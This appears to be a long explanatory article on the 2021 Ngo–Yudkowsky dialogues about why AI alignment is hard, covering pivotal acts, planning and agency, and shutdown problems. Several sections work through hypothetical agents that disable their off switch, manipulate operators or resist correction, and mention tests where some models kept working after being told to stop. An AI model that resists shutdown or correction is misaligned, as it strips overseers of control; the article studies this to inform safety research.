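# Richard Ngo's 2021 dialogues with Eliezer Yudkowsky on why AI alignment is hard

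## The 2021 conversations and the pivotal act they started from

In September and October 2021, the researchers Richard Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated in a private chatroom how hard it is to align a highly capable AI, that is, to get it to pursue what its makers intend. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that Yudkowsky co-founded, set up the chatroom and later published the logs nearly in full. Yudkowsky held that alignment is extremely difficult and that humanity was not on course to manage it. Ngo was very uncertain how difficult it would be and saw several ways in which people might never face the worst of it. Much of their disagreement goes back to the first 15 minutes, when Yudkowsky said that the first builders of such an AI would have to use it for a "pivotal act", one that stops anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world.

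### Participants, format and dates

Yudkowsky was a senior researcher at MIRI, according to MIRI's blog. Ngo had been a research engineer at the AI company DeepMind and had written a report, *AGI Safety from First Principles*. The introduction to *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations*, the series containing the logs, lists him as "now at OpenAI". He was working there on AI governance and forecasting when Filan (2022) interviewed him the following March in *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*. Nate Soares, also of MIRI, moderated. According to MIRI's index of the conversations, he was writing up the MIRI leadership's views on the risk of catastrophe in the same two weeks, so he was not neutral. During the sessions he mostly kept time and asked for paraphrases.

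The three typed live on Discord for three or four hours at a stretch, with a break for lunch, while invited spectators read along. Between sessions, Ngo summarised both positions in a shared document and Yudkowsky corrected the wording. Rob Bensinger edited the logs and posted them in *2021 MIRI Conversations*. According to the note that opens the first log, *Ngo and Yudkowsky on alignment difficulty* (2021), the editors fixed typos, moved some messages for clarity and removed a few names, but cut nothing else of substance. Yudkowsky warned that some of the early replies look evasive because he had arrived with guesses about where Ngo was stuck, while Ngo had arrived with questions. He also asked readers not to present any single point as his main idea, because what he argues in such a conversation depends on what the other person doubts.

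The live sessions of 5 and 8 September covered pivotal acts and the nature of planning. On 14 September, in the session published as *Ngo and Yudkowsky on AI capability gains*, Ngo argued that Yudkowsky was wrong about planning in much the same way he had earlier been wrong about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves its own design and so gets better at improving it further. Ngo circulated a written case for his view on 25 September, and the last session followed on 4 October. The log of the first two sessions appeared on the forum LessWrong on 15 November 2021 and that of 14 September on 18 November, according to the archive of GreaterWrong (2021), a mirror of the forum. The October log is dated 21 February 2022 in the GreaterWrong listing. MIRI closed the wider series, which also included Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and others, on 2 March 2022 with *Shah and Yudkowsky on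 alignment failures*.

### The terms of the debate

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an AI that can learn and perform across most domains, as humans can. Ngo told Filan that this definition is imprecise because nobody yet understands in detail how general intelligence works. Ngo and Yudkowsky used GPT-3 as their reference point for the AI of the time. OpenAI had released this language model in 2020, after training it to predict what comes next in a very large body of text. It could answer questions and do some reasoning, but it lost coherence over longer stretches, and neither man considered it an AGI.

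In these logs, "consequentialism" means choosing actions or plans by searching for those that lead to a given outcome, rather than the moral theory of the same name. A reader commenting on the first log traced this use of the word to a 2007 essay by Yudkowsky, which gives an example from animal research. Food sits in a locked transparent box, the key to that box sits in a second box, and so on through five boxes. A similar chain of five boxes leads to nothing. Chimpanzees choosing between the two starting keys can learn to pick the right one by working back from the food to the key.

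The usual mathematical picture of such a chooser is an agent that maximises expected utility. For each action a, the agent multiplies the probability of every possible outcome o by the value U(o) it places on that outcome, and adds up the results:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o), with the sum running over all outcomes o.

It then takes the action with the highest total. This can conflict with corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let people shut it down or change its goals. Suppose an agent assigns a value of 100 to finishing its task and 0 to anything else, and there is a 10% chance that its operators will switch it off first. Leaving the switch alone is worth 0.9 × 100 = 90. Disabling the switch is worth 100 if doing so has no downside. So the agent disables it, even though the calculation includes no fear or dislike of shutdown. Yudkowsky recalled that people at a workshop spent several days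 looking for a system that would let people shut it down without also manipulating them into doing so, but that every proposal failed.

### From a short window to a dangerous machine

Ngo began on 5 September by agreeing that aligning arbitrarily capable AIs looked very difficult. But he doubted that humans would have to do it alone, since at some point AIs would be doing most of the work. He had no particular method in mind, and he thought the evidence of the previous decade made the problem look easier than before. He then asked which AIs Yudkowsky meant when he called alignment hard.

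Yudkowsky answered by asking what the AI would be for. Once people could build AGI and scale it to dangerously superhuman levels, he expected very few actors to have it for the first three months to two years. That was the best case, which assumed people had already resolved many other social difficulties. During this period, those few actors could choose not to scale their systems far enough to destroy the world. Afterwards, too many others would have the code, and any of them could turn it up, by which he later said he meant running it with longer loops on more chips. Restraint by the first few would delay the danger, and somebody would have to use that delay to make the world safe from everyone who got AGI later.

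He added that if people could do that without superhuman AI, they could do it today, and he knew of no such act. The first builders would therefore need their AGI to do it, and the AGI would need enough power to "flip the gameboard". He thought the ability to find such effective plans was dangerous in itself, whatever the makers wanted it for. The builders should therefore look for the least dangerous act that is still sufficient, and align the system well enough to perform that one act without killing everybody.

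This sets a lower standard than many people associate with the word "alignment". In a later essay, *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky wrote that he would accept a powerful AGI that carried out a pivotal engineering task with a less than even chance of killing more than a billion people. He also insisted that his argument was conditional on people carrying on as they were. When Ngo's summary had him saying that alignment techniques "will not be good enough", he objected that this amounted to lying down and dying. He said people were well over an order of magnitude away from surviving on their current course, but they might change it. Ngo offered to add "on our current trajectory", and Yudkowsky agreed.

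Yudkowsky's argument depends heavily on the length of the window, which he stated without deriving. If the leaders had ten years, slower measures could accomplish some of what he assigned to a single act. He gave a related estimate later that day, saying he mostly expected less than five years between roughly human-level AGI and AGI that destroys the world when someone turns it up, though he allowed that reality might surprise him.

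### Melting the GPUs

Yudkowsky's example of a pivotal act was to build self-replicating nanosystems, molecular-scale machines that work in the open air, and use them only to melt all GPUs, the chips on which developers train AI. This was a stand-in for another act that he had in mind but declined to name. Both acts required a similar level of power and were similarly far from anything that politicians, or perhaps even effective altruists, would contemplate. He thought the real candidate was easier to align, because nanosystems in the open world run into many complicated details. Using a stand-in also let him tell anyone outraged by the idea that he was not planning to do it.

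One reader of Ngo and Yudkowsky asked why such nanosystems should be harder to align than self-driving cars, and another pointed out that the alignment problem lies with the AI that designs them. The first reader then suggested that people could test the designs in isolation and teach the AI only physics and chemistry, so that it would know too little about the world to take it over. Yudkowsky's own expectations were similar. He thought that the first workable alignment solution, if one came at all, would be 98% keeping the AI from thinking about dangerous topics it did not need. The other 2% would be having it think about one dangerous topic without finding a strategy there that kills its makers, and teaching it only physics and chemistry would not help with that.

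The argument is hard to check because the act is secret. The GPU example shows how much power Yudkowsky thought necessary, but not that every sufficient act needs as much. He based that claim on having looked for an act that needed less and found none. On 8 September he said he could think of nothing that an AI just barely smarter than a human could do to change the game, apart from building an aligned AI.

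### Ngo's candidates

That exception was close to Ngo's first suggestion, that an AI make progress on the alignment problem faster than humans can. Yudkowsky replied that such an AI would need to be extremely well aligned to begin with. It would have to write AI code and model human psychology in great detail, and he considered both more dangerous than engineering nanosystems, which he already called lethally dangerous. He thought anyone able to do this safely would do better to first perform some other pivotal act that needs less alignment technology. He later called the plan a chicken-and-egg problem, since an AI fit for the job would already be fully aligned.

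Ngo called this a crux. Alignment research seemed to him a matter of solving intellectual problems, and an AI might become very good at that before it became any good at seeking power. He offered mathematics as a clearer case, and Yudkowsky conceded some of the point. If aliens promised to save the world in return for a machine-readable proof of the ABC conjecture, a famous problem in number theory, Yudkowsky thought people could plausibly survive by training a shallow system on enormous numbers of proofs and letting it search. He would drop everything else for a pivotal act that required only proving theorems, but he knew of no theorem that would be enough. When Ngo wrote in his case of 25 September about AIs that only answer questions, Yudkowsky asked in the margin which restricted set of questions would be enough to save the world.

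Ngo raised the other two candidates, both political, only towards the end of the second session. The first was to monitor all AGI projects so closely that the United States and China could work on a joint one without either suspecting the other of racing in private. Yudkowsky replied that countries do not behave like that in history books, and that monitoring at a politically feasible level would fail once the know-how had spread. He added that the plan relied little on AI, so if it could work, people could start on it now, though he asked them not to try because it would backfire. Although he doubted that governments would cooperate in this way, he later called in *Time* magazine for a moratorium on further AI training runs, as Dwarkesh Patel noted in an interview with him.

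Ngo's last suggestion was to produce arguments, demonstrations or proofs of the danger that would frighten key decision-makers into holding back progress. Yudkowsky thought sufficiently compelling arguments would amount to superhuman manipulation, which he considered about the worst domain in which to try to align anything. That worry is fair for an AI whose job is to persuade, but it applies less to demonstrations and proofs, because an experiment that others can repeat doesn't rely on its designer's eloquence. Ngo did not take this up. He had predicted that Yudkowsky would find both political acts too weak, and he thought they were better placed to discuss cognition than geopolitics.

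### "Builds in doom by default"

Late on 5 September, Ngo objected to the whole approach. Yudkowsky had complained that people with vague models can always imagine that some alignment method works, and had asked what Ngo knew, as opposed to what he didn't know, that implied alignment was doable. Ngo granted the point but thought it was partly a product of the pivotal-act framing, which "builds in doom by default". Under that framing, the world ends unless somebody performs one decisive act, so an optimist has to name the act, and every gap in the answer counts in the pessimist's favor.

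Ngo had sketched a different sequence shortly before. People would first use such AIs to create great wealth and a lot of useful science, the world would come to take the prospect of AGI seriously, and developers would gather a very large amount of data for rewarding AIs that follow instructions. These changes would put people in a different position when they met the later danger, though none of them is a pivotal act. Yudkowsky replied with his estimate of less than five years.

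Yudkowsky answered Ngo's objection by offering to discuss the framing if Ngo considered it a crux. It was a big crux for Yudkowsky, since so many people's optimism rests on the belief that less dangerous uses of AGI can save the world. But he preferred to keep to one line of discussion, and Ngo agreed to work within the framing for the time being, so they left the point unresolved. Much of what Yudkowsky said over the following month assumes that only a strong AI is useful, and a reader who shares Ngo's doubt can accept a good deal of it without sharing Yudkowsky's pessimism.

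### Nuclear weapons as a precedent

The discussion returned to politics at the end of the 4 October session, recorded in "Ngo and Yudkowsky on scientific reasoning and pivotal acts" (2022), after Soares asked for concrete ways in which things could go right. Ngo thought that better options appear as people learn how a technology works. Limiting computing power had seemed much less obvious when progress appeared to depend on algorithms, but by 2021 it looked promising. Arms control is also easier to plan once people know how uranium enrichment works. He imagined a Yudkowsky of the 1930s predicting that, thirty years after the first atomic bomb, anyone would be able to build one in their back yard, and admitted that he could not have refuted this at the time.

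Yudkowsky agreed that nuclear weapons had gone surprisingly well, but pointed out that not every country can mine uranium, centrifuges stayed hard to build, and nobody has an incentive to start a nuclear war. He pictured AGI as more like a bomb that produces a growing stream of gold until, at some unmarked point, it ignites the atmosphere. Carl Shulman of the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, who was following the session, offered the biological weapons treaty as a less successful precedent. He said it had no provisions for verification because the powers did not care much, whereas the nuclear and chemical agreements had them and worked. He thought the AI equivalent would be a pleasant statement of safety principles that everyone signs and nobody enforces. Yudkowsky found this all too plausible.

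Yudkowsky conceded that a narrow global supply chain might let governments control training chips. Ngo then cited an OpenAI estimate that algorithms had become 44 times more efficient in seven years. Yudkowsky accepted that, if governments held all the training chips, the great powers could keep an AGI locked up through seven years of such progress, provided that it was like a bomb in that nobody would be tempted to turn it up and everybody would know where the fatal threshold lay. That would extend his window well past two years, but he thought real AGI would not meet those conditions. He also worried about a new paradigm on the scale of deep learning, after which governments would have to control individual GPUs. Ngo did not expect another shift of that kind.

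Ngo ended by saying that he would next work out concrete governance plans, which would take quite a long time. Soares saw two large cruxes in the debate. The first was whether AI systems would acquire a "deep generality" that takes them quickly from harmless to dangerous. The second was how easily politics, or harmless AI, could end the period of acute risk. Soares suspected that progress on the second had to wait for Ngo's plans.

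## Whether strong planning can be separated from pursuing goals

Ngo's hope that AIs could do much of the alignment work rested on a possibility he raised on 5 September, that people might build AIs that understand the world far better than humans do but are much less agentic. By this he roughly meant that they would have fewer large-scale motivations and less ability to pursue them over long periods. He thought an AI that had learned mainly to make predictions would, by default, lack much of the machinery that humans use to pursue goals. Yudkowsky replied that people who propose an AI that does X but not Y often don't realise what X and Y have in common.

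### Red cars and blue cars

He compared this to a system that learns to drive red cars. Its developers never show it a blue car, but it can drive one anyway, because the two tasks need almost the same skills. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a neural network bit by bit to improve its score, finds whatever works for red cars, and that works for blue ones too. Developers could perhaps get the system to refuse to drive blue cars. Yudkowsky later said that in principle they could build one that can't drive them, but that the first red-car driver they happen to find is liable to drive both.

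Yudkowsky called the shared skills deep problem-solving patterns. Humans have a brain region for vision but none for designing cars, so they design cars with abilities that evolved for other things, such as chipping handaxes and dealing with other humans. A shallow pattern is a memorised regularity that fails a little way outside the examples it came from. Yudkowsky thought GPT-3 was made up of huge numbers of these, and suspected that adding more layers to such models would not be enough to produce an AGI. Ngo pointed out that GPT-3 could do a fair amount of reasoning without being very agentic, so reasoning could be separated from agency. The line between deep and shallow was hard to draw. Yudkowsky would have liked to say that GPT-4 might learn to multiply 27 by 18 and still not know the area of a 27-by-18-metre rectangle. But he admitted that Codex, OpenAI's programming model, had already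 shown how close those two problems are.

Ngo thought that humans combine intelligence with a desire for power because of how they evolved. Humans inherit little of their parents' knowledge, so each generation has to learn about the world again. Their ancestors spent their time surviving rather than doing mathematics, and lived in groups that rewarded seeking power. Ngo thought that training an AI on research problems would put far less pressure on it to seek power. He also argued that it should be easier to build an AI with Einstein's ability at science than one equally good at taking over the world, because evolution has hardly optimised human brains for science.

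Yudkowsky broadly agreed, but said that anyone who doesn't know what the two abilities share will overestimate how far the first can go without the second. Ngo said there was also a bias in the other direction, because people who don't know how abilities work tend to lump them together. Yudkowsky accepted this, and said that someone who had never heard of eyes and ears would expect any creature that sees to hear as well. The red-car analogy can't settle which bias is larger, because everyone already knows that a car's color doesn't affect how it is driven, while Ngo and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether science and seizing power are that similar. Yudkowsky said that he had repeatedly failed to explain why he thought they were, and that people might need the equivalent of homework exercises to see it.

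### From theorems to experiments

He did explain why theorem-proving might be safer than science. Human mathematicians pursue goals, since they prove smaller theorems on the way to larger ones. But an AI might leave that part to a separate search program, like the one in DeepMind's game-playing system AlphaZero, and the program might be powerful enough without reflecting on itself. A computer can also check a proof, whereas people have to understand and judge a scientific result. Science requires hypotheses about the real world, so the AI has to model that world. On many interpretations it also requires experiments, and designing one is a form of planning, because it means searching for a set-up whose consequences will distinguish two hypotheses.

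Ngo replied that modelling the world is a matter of degree, and that an AI studying a file of particle collider results is very different from a human moving about in a body. Yudkowsky accepted that an AI that only analyses data it had no part in producing might be less dangerous than an active scientist, but said training could still produce an active scientist because that is a simple way of doing the job. He also knew of no pivotal act that requires only the ability to analyse such data.

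Ngo then imagined an AI trained on experiments lasting a few hours or days. It might reason very well in that time but lose track of what it was doing after a week, because nothing in its training rewarded a long memory. Yudkowsky pointed to Transformer-XL, a language model that, as he remembered it, trained on passages of about 380 tokens (short pieces of text) and then handled about 4,000. He would not have been surprised by a hundredfold increase either. Ngo would have been a little surprised, but expected one eventually. If so, training on short tasks limits how long an AI can keep track of a task less reliably than Ngo's example requires.

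### The hypothetical planner

On 8 September Ngo asked why a planning system couldn't produce plans the way the visual cortex recognises objects, without pursuing anything. Yudkowsky said this was like asking for "nonwet water", because a plan is a path through time to some outcome. He suggested imagining a time machine that emits whatever output will lead to more paperclips. It has no mind or wishes, but its outputs would be as dangerous as those of an AI that wanted paperclips, because killing the people in the way would lead to more paperclips.

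Ngo refined the idea to a planner that receives a description of a situation, possibly an imaginary one, and a goal, and writes down a plan for getting from one to the other. Such a planner reasons about consequences, but it doesn't choose its own outputs in order to bring anything about. Yudkowsky agreed that this was a coherent design and would be somewhat safer. But he doubted that ordinary training would produce it, and he warned that a plan that kills its operators in an imagined situation might also kill them in the real one. He added that if someone gives the planner a description of the actual world, it becomes the dangerous machine without any internal change. Soares pointed out that it would still only describe plans, not carry them out. Yudkowsky replied that one line of code would remove that difference.

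Ngo's distinction still partly holds after this reply, because a planner without aims of its own will not add the line of code. People would have to add it or follow the plan themselves, and they would want to, since a plan for an imaginary world saves nobody. Safety therefore depends on whether the plan harms those who follow it.

Ngo next asked whether training could get an AI to spend 99% of its time on the problem itself and 1% on manipulating the people who will carry out the plan. He said he meant only a rough division, like the one between moving and thinking in humans. Yudkowsky answered that an AI designing nanosystems while spending 1% of its time on how to kill its operators is lethal, and that the share would have to be so small that the AI never completes the thought. He added that the AI itself would not separate the two kinds of thinking, because both are ways of getting to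 the outcome.

Yudkowsky's answer shows that a share of effort is a poor measure of safety, but it doesn't show that training can't push the share low enough. When Ngo summarized him as saying that no training regime would do this, he narrowed the claim to the regimes people would come up with first, in the three months to two years available. Ngo suggested comparing how much reward a nanoengineering AI gets from modelling humans with how much it gets from better engineering. Yudkowsky replied that humans never gained evolutionary fitness from nuclear power plants, and that they became able to build them because they were selected for making handaxes and scheming. Ngo thought this happened only because each human generation had to learn new goals, and they didn't discuss the point further.

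### Apples, oranges and lasers

On 12 September Soares wrote up what he thought Yudkowsky had been trying to say. He imagined a plan for founding a company that would make the founder rich almost every time someone followed it, whatever rivals or accidents turned up. To work that well, the plan would have to include ways of noticing obstacles and getting around them, perhaps including superhuman methods of finding competitors' weak points. This would make the plan frightening no matter who or what wrote it. The same applies to an AI that revises its plans as it goes, whether or not humans check them.

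A plan also has to avoid working against itself. Yudkowsky's example was someone who pays five apples for an item on Monday, sells it for two oranges on Tuesday, and then swaps the two oranges for four apples. Each round costs one apple, so a trader who starts with 20 has ten left after ten rounds. No consistent set of values fits these trades:

U(2 oranges) ≥ U(5 apples) and U(4 apples) ≥ U(2 oranges), so U(4 apples) ≥ U(5 apples).

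A trader who likes apples can't accept that loss, and training that punishes it will push the trader towards choices that look as if they came from a single utility function, even if no such function is written down inside. Yudkowsky regarded utility as the one known structure that many theorems point to, though Ngo doubted that the theory justified this much confidence. Soares added that the theorems don't determine what the plan aims at, so a very competent plan could aim at almost anything.

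He compared a good plan to a laser that has to hit a narrow, distant target, refocusing in fog and redirecting itself when it meets mirrors. In this analogy, humans scatter the beam when they shut the AI down and put up mirrors when they change its goals. People therefore want a plan that corrects for nearly every disturbance except the ones they cause on purpose, which, in the words MIRI quotes in its index, is "a very unnatural sort of object". Yudkowsky liked the analogy and said it showed why corrigibility conflicts with powerful planning. However, it assumes that the target is fixed and doesn't include stopping on request.

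### Obedience and paperclips

Ngo had questioned that assumption on 5 September. He thought obedience was as plausible a rough goal for a mind as maximising paperclips, the field's stock example of a pointless aim. If developers trained an AI on a lot of data that rewarded obedience, he expected obedience to become about as strong in it as the survival instinct is in humans. He thought this would be a good starting point, though not a guarantee.

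Yudkowsky asked whether Ngo meant obedience as strong as the human instinct to maximise genetic fitness. Evolution selected very hard for fitness, and humans ended up wanting things that used to correlate with it. Ngo answered that human ancestors could not have understood the concept of fitness, so evolution could hardly have made them want it directly. This is a fair reply, because an AI may well understand obedience, but it could still learn a similar goal instead, such as doing whatever earns a high rating.

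Yudkowsky also asked why a book of regulations is so much more unwieldy than a hunter-gatherer. In a complicated world, even a simple goal requires complicated behaviour, and a rulebook that specified all of that behaviour would need an unmanageable number of instructions. Ngo agreed, but his claim was about high-level goals, and an obedient agent could plan flexibly to do what people tell it. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who was following the discussion, added that people are right to prefer that others follow rules, because this makes them easier to trust, and that they accept some loss of competence in return. Yudkowsky offered to explain next time why he thought obedience was a less natural goal than making paperclips. Ngo chose to start the next session with search instead, so the laser analogy is the closest these two sessions come to an answer.

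### Paying an agent to accept shutdown

Extending the earlier example of an agent that disables its off switch shows the difficulty. The numbers are again only illustrative. Finishing the task is still worth 100 and being shut down 0, but the chance that the operators press the shutdown button is now 20%. Disabling the button lowers the agent's utility by 1, and so does getting somebody to press it. The designers can try to remove the motive for tampering by giving the agent extra utility if it shuts down.

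| Payment on shutdown | Leave the button alone | Disable it | Get it pressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 99 | −1 |
| 100 | 100 | 99 | 99 |
| 120 | 104 | 99 | 119 |

With no compensation the agent still disables the button, and with compensation of 120 it gets itself shut down. With 100 it leaves the button alone, as it would with any amount between 95 and 101.25 in this example. If the agent loses only 0.1 by tampering, the range shrinks to between 99.5 and 100.125.

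Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) proved in *Corrigibility* that, in general, an agent has a reason to prevent the press of its shutdown button if the reward for the press is too low, and to cause it if the reward is too high. In their simplest case, the right reward equals the most the agent could get if nobody pressed the button. Making an AI indifferent in this way goes back to Armstrong's *Utility indifference* (2010), which describes a person with a finger on a detonator in case the AI turns on humanity. Goldstein (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, defends building AIs that want to shut down, arguing that one that escaped control would switch itself off. Soares and colleagues had warned that such an agent might deliberately cause harm so that people would press the button, but Goldstein considers this problem less serious.

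Even exact compensation gives the agent no reason to keep the button working. Suppose a wire has come loose and reattaching it reduces the agent's utility by 1. If the agent leaves the button dead, it finishes its task and gets 100. If it repairs the wire, it can expect 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 − 1 = 99, so it leaves the wire alone. Arbital's *Utility indifference* therefore lists wanting to preserve the switch as a separate requirement. Soares and colleagues also wanted a corrigible agent to repair its safety measures, and to build new agents only if those obey shutdown commands too. They knew of no design that met all their conditions.

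The paper rejects the obvious remedy of adding penalties for deceiving people or blocking the button, because the agent would then search for methods that the penalties don't cover. It compares such penalties to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns bread. The paper supports Yudkowsky's claim that corrigibility doesn't come by default, but he co-wrote it, so it isn't independent support. It also shows only that particular designs fail for agents that maximise expected utility, not that every design must.

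### Uncertainty about what people want

The computer scientist Stuart Russell proposed that an AI should be unsure what humans want and learn it from their behaviour. If somebody reaches for the off switch, that is evidence that the AI's plan is bad, so it has a reason to stop. Yudkowsky objected that once the AI has learned enough, it gets no new information from the human's wishes, a problem he called "fully updated (non-)deference".

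Suppose a plan is worth 100 if it is good, −100 if it is bad, and 0 if a human stops it. The human always stops a bad plan, but also stops a good one 5% of the time by mistake. An AI that is 60% sure its plan is good expects 57 from allowing the human to stop it and 20 from going ahead regardless, so it defers. If it is 99.9% sure, it expects about 94.9 from deferring and 99.8 from going ahead, so it goes ahead even if the human tries to stop it.

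This does no harm if the AI is right, but it is dangerous if the designers made a mistake in how the AI learns what people want, because more evidence will then make it confident of the wrong thing. Soares and colleagues gave the example of an AI that is supposed to maximise people's inner satisfaction. It would try to learn whether opiates or stimulants work better and resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people.

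The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, defends the approach. He argues that an urgent request to stop is strong evidence that something terrible may happen, and that an agent that cares about human preferences should give this a lot of weight. He compares such an agent to a dog that wants to eat something disgusting but prefers to drop it once its owner asks. On his account, the arguments for shutdown resistance must also assume that AIs will be badly confused about human wishes or largely indifferent to them. That is a fair point, but the drugging example shows one way the confusion could arise. In tests that Thorstad reviews, and in newer ones by Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) in *ShutdownMod*, models from 2025 and 2026 usually stopped when clearly told to, but some carried on with their task.

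### Agents with incomplete preferences

The philosopher Elliott Thornley challenges Yudkowsky's claim more directly in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025). He accepts that the payment has to be almost exactly right if an agent can rank every pair of outcomes, and proposes to train agents that can't. For example, someone may have no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream, and none between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, but prefer mint with chips to plain mint. No utility function can represent these preferences. Thornley's agents have preferences between "lives" of the same length, but none between a shorter life and a longer one, however good either is.

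Thornley's example is an agent that wants paperclips. If it allows shutdown, it makes one paperclip and then has a 10% chance of surviving to make two more. If it resists, it loses the first paperclip but has a 90% chance of making the other two. An ordinary maximiser expects 1.2 paperclips from allowing shutdown and 1.8 from resisting, so it resists. Thornley's agent instead compares the options separately for each possible length of its life. In a short life, it makes one paperclip if it allows shutdown and none if it resists. In a long life, it makes three if it allows shutdown and two if it resists. The agent therefore allows shutdown, even though it still has the same bad goal.

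Yudkowsky's apple trader illustrates the danger of inconsistent preferences, but incomplete preferences can also lead an agent into a series of losing trades. Thornley replies that an agent can avoid this by making a plan and sticking to it. Some philosophers consider that irrational, but engineers only need to be able to build an agent that does it. If Thornley is right, an agent can avoid losing trades without having a single utility function, and its competence doesn't imply that it will resist shutdown.

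Thornley's proposal has gaps. The agent might accidentally build its paperclip factory on top of the shutdown button. It might also resist shutdown, survive, and take this as evidence of its own power, which can make resisting attractive again. Thornley expects such cases to be rare or easy to manage. He also aims only for agents that allow shutdown, which is less than full corrigibility. His agents will not give up resources to change how long they are likely to run, so they would not spend any to repair a broken button.

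Thorstad objects that this indifference makes agents less useful. In his example, a game lasts two moves unless the agent presses a button that adds three more, and an agent trained to be neutral picks a length at random, however many coins the longer game offers. Thornley answers that agents in the real world can rarely be certain how long they will run. In that case, he says, his agents would act as if they could not affect the chance of shutdown at any given moment, and they could still make long-term investments. But an agent that will not spend resources to stop its operators from switching it off will not spend them to prevent a power cut that would end its run either, so it stops correcting for some ordinary obstacles as well as for its operators' interference.

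## How much useful work AI could do before it became dangerous

Ngo only needed AIs to do a great deal of useful work, including alignment research, before they became dangerous, even if any AI that plans well eventually acquires goals of its own. He explained why he expected this in his written case of 25 September, which Yudkowsky and several others annotated. He and Yudkowsky returned to the most disputed parts on 4 October.

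### Ngo's written case

The document begins with chess, which people regarded as the pinnacle of human reasoning until a program that was useless for anything else beat the best players. Go required more flexible learning, but the systems that mastered it could still do nothing else, and Ngo thought the same was true of those for StarCraft, Dota and protein folding. He expected this pattern to continue, with AIs becoming superhuman at proving theorems, programming, many other white-collar jobs and many kinds of scientific research before they reached AGI. They might even pass many versions of the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person. Yudkowsky accepted this only for restricted versions, since a machine that could fool any judge would have to fool an AGI. Chatbots have since passed five-minute versions.

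Ngo also rejected a sharp line between GPT-3's memorised patterns and general intelligence. He argued that to memorise more and more patterns, a system has to represent them abstractly and infer some parts from others. If the patterns come from the real world, the system gradually builds a model of that world. This view fitted the success of deep learning better than Yudkowsky's, though Ngo admitted that he had adopted it only after seeing that success.

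Yudkowsky agreed that memorising more patterns requires more understanding, but said that a particular design can still reach a limit on how deep its understanding gets. This had happened to the designs before the transformer, the type of network behind GPT-3. He counted GPT-3 as some evidence for the rival view, because Dario Amodei, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, seemed to have predicted something like it. But it didn't persuade him that the same design with 300 trillion parameters, about 1,700 times as many as GPT-3, would equal a human.

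Ngo expected three kinds of training to contribute to AGI. In self-supervised training, a model learns from unlabelled text, code or video. In task-based reinforcement learning, developers reward an AI for doing well on bounded tasks, probably using human ratings. In open-ended reinforcement learning, they reward it for achieving long-term goals in rich environments. Most of Ngo's probability of catastrophe came from AGIs trained mainly this way. He thought such AGIs were a long way off, because feedback on long-term goals comes slowly in the real world and rich artificial worlds are hard to build. He expected AIs trained on bounded tasks to have changed the situation by then.

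Yudkowsky could agree about bounded tasks on one interpretation, but said that all or nearly all the safety came from the bounds rather than the human ratings. He didn't expect artificial worlds to be much of a bottleneck, since setting a problem usually takes less effort than solving it. He accepted "a long way away" only in the sense of "years, plural". The distinction between the two kinds of reinforcement learning has since become harder to draw, because developers now train models on long programming jobs, which have a definite end but require much of the persistence that Ngo associated with long-term goals.

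### Chimpanzees and humans

Ngo expected Yudkowsky to reply that a system of memorised patterns must change sharply before it can reason about unfamiliar subjects, as human ancestors apparently did. Ngo doubted that human ancestors had gone through such a change, because human and chimpanzee brains are very similar and evolution had little time to change the underlying algorithms after the two lines split. He preferred to explain the gap in ability by smaller differences. Humans have brains three or four times as large, grow up in a rich culture, and have small adaptations, such as infants' attention to language and readiness to imitate, that make them much better at learning from others.

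On this account, chimpanzees have a fair amount of general intelligence, but evolution did not select for applying it to technology, because inventions are of little use to a species that can't preserve them. Ngo thought culture grows only if each generation copies the last very faithfully. For example, suppose each generation invents one new technique and passes on a fraction f of everything it knows. The stock of techniques then settles at 1/(1 − f), which is 10 if f is 90% and 100 if f is 99%, with no change in intelligence. Developers train AIs on human culture from the beginning, so Ngo did not expect later systems to make a similar leap by acquiring it.

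He predicted from this that chimpanzees could do manual jobs, and perhaps operate machinery, if they had human adaptations for learning and cooperation and were raised in a human culture. He cited Washoe, a chimpanzee raised in a human family, as moderately impressive but very uncertain evidence. He also predicted that a species with a chimpanzee's general intelligence would be superhuman at science if it were as well adapted to abstract research as chimpanzees are to physical survival. His last prediction was that an AI trained only to answer questions would have about as much difficulty acting in the world as chimpanzees have learning science.

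The alignment researcher Beth Barnes doubted the last comparison. She found it plausible that predicting the world and influencing it have much more in common than surviving among chimpanzees and doing science do. Ngo replied that Yudkowsky thought all these tasks were similar for a general intelligence, so her point did little to support Yudkowsky's view. Barnes answered that she wasn't defending Yudkowsky, only disagreeing with Ngo. Her objection is serious because a model that can predict what a person will do next already has much of what it needs to influence that person.

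Shulman suggested that culture might not be the only source of such steep gains. An AI that makes fewer mistakes per step could carry out much longer chains of reasoning in programming, management or persuasion. For example, if a job has 100 steps and any mistake ruins it, a worker with a 5% chance of error at each step succeeds in 0.6% of attempts, while one with a 1% chance succeeds in 37%. A smooth improvement in reliability could look like a jump in ability, even if Ngo was right about chimpanzees. AIs might also form kinds of "super-culture" that don't work for humans.

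Yudkowsky would not give his full account of the gap. He thought that a correct list of what GPT-like systems lacked would help people build AGI, and he didn't want to win the argument with a wrong one. In his remarks of 8 September about selection for scheming, he had only sketched an account in which early humans became good at modelling other minds and then turned this ability on themselves, which made their intelligence much more general.

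On 4 October he added that complicated systems often have thresholds, so if human history contained one, people should expect AI's history to contain others. He also said that brains can't be enlarged or joined together at will, while an AI might run on more hardware. Ngo replied that it was difficult at the time to give a neural network more computation while it was running. He also thought that humans would smooth out any thresholds by doing whatever AIs could not yet do. Early humans had no other intelligent species to learn from.

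Ngo's explanation would weaken the human example as evidence for a jump, but it doesn't rule out jumps from other causes. Yudkowsky appeals to thresholds without indicating where any of them lie, and outsiders couldn't check the more detailed model behind his argument because he had reasons for keeping it secret.

### Between the village idiot and Einstein

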